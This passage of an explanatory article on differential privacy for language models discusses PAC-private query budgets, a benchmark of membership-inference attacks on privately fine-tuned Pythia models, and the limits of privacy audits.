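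Querying a model trained with DP-SGD causes no further privacy loss, but a PAC-private system uses part of its privacy budget on every answer. Zhu and colleagues calculated the highest possible success rate for membership inference, in percent, at different budgets per answer.

| Answers | $2^{-8}$ nats each | $2^{-16}$ | $2^{-24}$ | $2^{-32}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4 | 50.3 | 50.02 | 50.00 |
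| 100 | 91.0 | 52.8 | 50.17 | 50.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 76.9 | 51.73 | 50.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 67.00 | 51.08 |

For text, each token counts as an answer, so a million answers is only about 2,000 replies of 500 tokens. The strictest budget in the table could cover 477 million tokens before the limit matched that of an epsilon of 1. The curator can't restore the budget by drawing a new training set, because after ten draws a record would have a 99.9% chance of having appeared in at least one.

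Releasing the real model's weights would end the protection, since the attacker knows all 128 models and could look for the match. Zhu and colleagues instead had their private classifier label 210,000 public images and trained a student model on the results. The student reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the limit on membership inference was 50.5%. The student's weights are post-processing of the private labels, so the curator can publish them. Nobody has yet done this for the text system.

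### How well does epsilon predict attacks?

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked privately fine-tuned language models to see how much protection a stated epsilon gives in practice. The models were pretrained on the Pile, so they knew which texts came from the same sources as the pretraining data. They fine-tuned all the parameters, only the last layer, LoRA matrices, or a prefix (a short set of trained vectors that the model processes before each text).

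The strongest attack tested compared the fine-tuned model with a shadow model, which the attacker had fine-tuned in the same way on different examples from the same dataset. A weaker version compared the fine-tuned model only with the public pretrained model. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is random guessing) for Pythia 1B, a model with a billion parameters.

| Method and data | Strong attack, no privacy | Strong attack, epsilon 8 | Strong attack, epsilon 0.1 | Weaker attack, epsilon 8 |
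|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, chat dialogues | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Last layer, Enron emails | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| All parameters, GitHub code | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Prefix, GitHub code | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| LoRA, GitHub code | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Epsilon predicts these results poorly. At an epsilon of 8, the AUC for last-layer training ranged from 0.57 to 0.98 depending on the data. When all the parameters were trained on GitHub code, cutting epsilon from 8 to 0.1 didn't reduce leakage, though it should have reduced it sharply. Marek and colleagues conclude that LoRA usually gives the best trade-off. On GitHub code, LoRA had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.83 for full fine-tuning at the same perplexity.

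They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that data resembling the pretraining text leaks more. At an epsilon of 8, the strong attack's average AUC was 0.78 on such data and 0.73 on other data, but the order was reversed for last-layer training.

Some of the AUCs at an epsilon of 0.1 are too high to be consistent with the guarantee. Ignoring $\delta$, differential privacy limits the AUC to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

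which is 0.525 at an epsilon of 0.1 and 0.9997 at 8. An AUC of 0.80 implies an epsilon of at least 1.4, and a larger Pythia model reached 0.90, which implies at least 2.2. Either the training didn't deliver the stated epsilon or the attack detected something other than membership, such as a systematic difference between the training and comparison texts. Marek and colleagues also kept the best result from a range of attack settings, which raises the AUC, though probably not by this much. Until someone explains the gap, these results are poor evidence of what an epsilon of 0.1 achieves.

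Their canary test gave the opposite impression. At an epsilon of 0.1, average exposure was about 1.44, the score expected from a model that had never seen the canaries.

### What audits can establish

Like canary exposure, an attack's AUC can disprove a privacy claim but can't confirm one. If the members and non-members are comparable, an AUC above the claimed limit means the proof or the code is wrong. Even a strong attack tests only the records the auditor chose, and a single canary, like the one in the ATDP tests, can't reliably distinguish protection from luck. The result also depends on the choice of text, as VaultGemma's two memorization tests showed.

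Auditors also have to say which data they are testing. Marek and colleagues distinguish between audits of the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data, both together, and the pretraining data after fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning does little to protect the pretraining data. They found that Pythia 1B, after private fine-tuning, usually still reproduced more than 460 of 505 passages that a larger Pythia model had memorized. Prefix tuning at an epsilon of 0.1 lowered the number to about 430.

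Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani could measure leakage without an attack because their system has only 128 possible secrets. The system tracks exactly what an ideal attacker would believe, so the leakage is the average drop in that attacker's uncertainty. Over 100 sessions at each of three budgets, the leakage was about 17% of the amount the accounting deducted from the budget, probably because tokens on which all the models agree leak nothing but still use up budget. This estimate covers only leakage about which model is real, not the text that the system reveals.

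Most trainers can't list every possible secret, so they have to rely on attacks to measure leakage. The benchmark shows that choosing noise this way is risky. On the model with a last layer trained privately on chat data, the weaker attack had an AUC of 0.52 at an epsilon of 8. A trainer might have concluded that there was room to cut the noise, but the stronger attack had an AUC of 0.98 on the same model.
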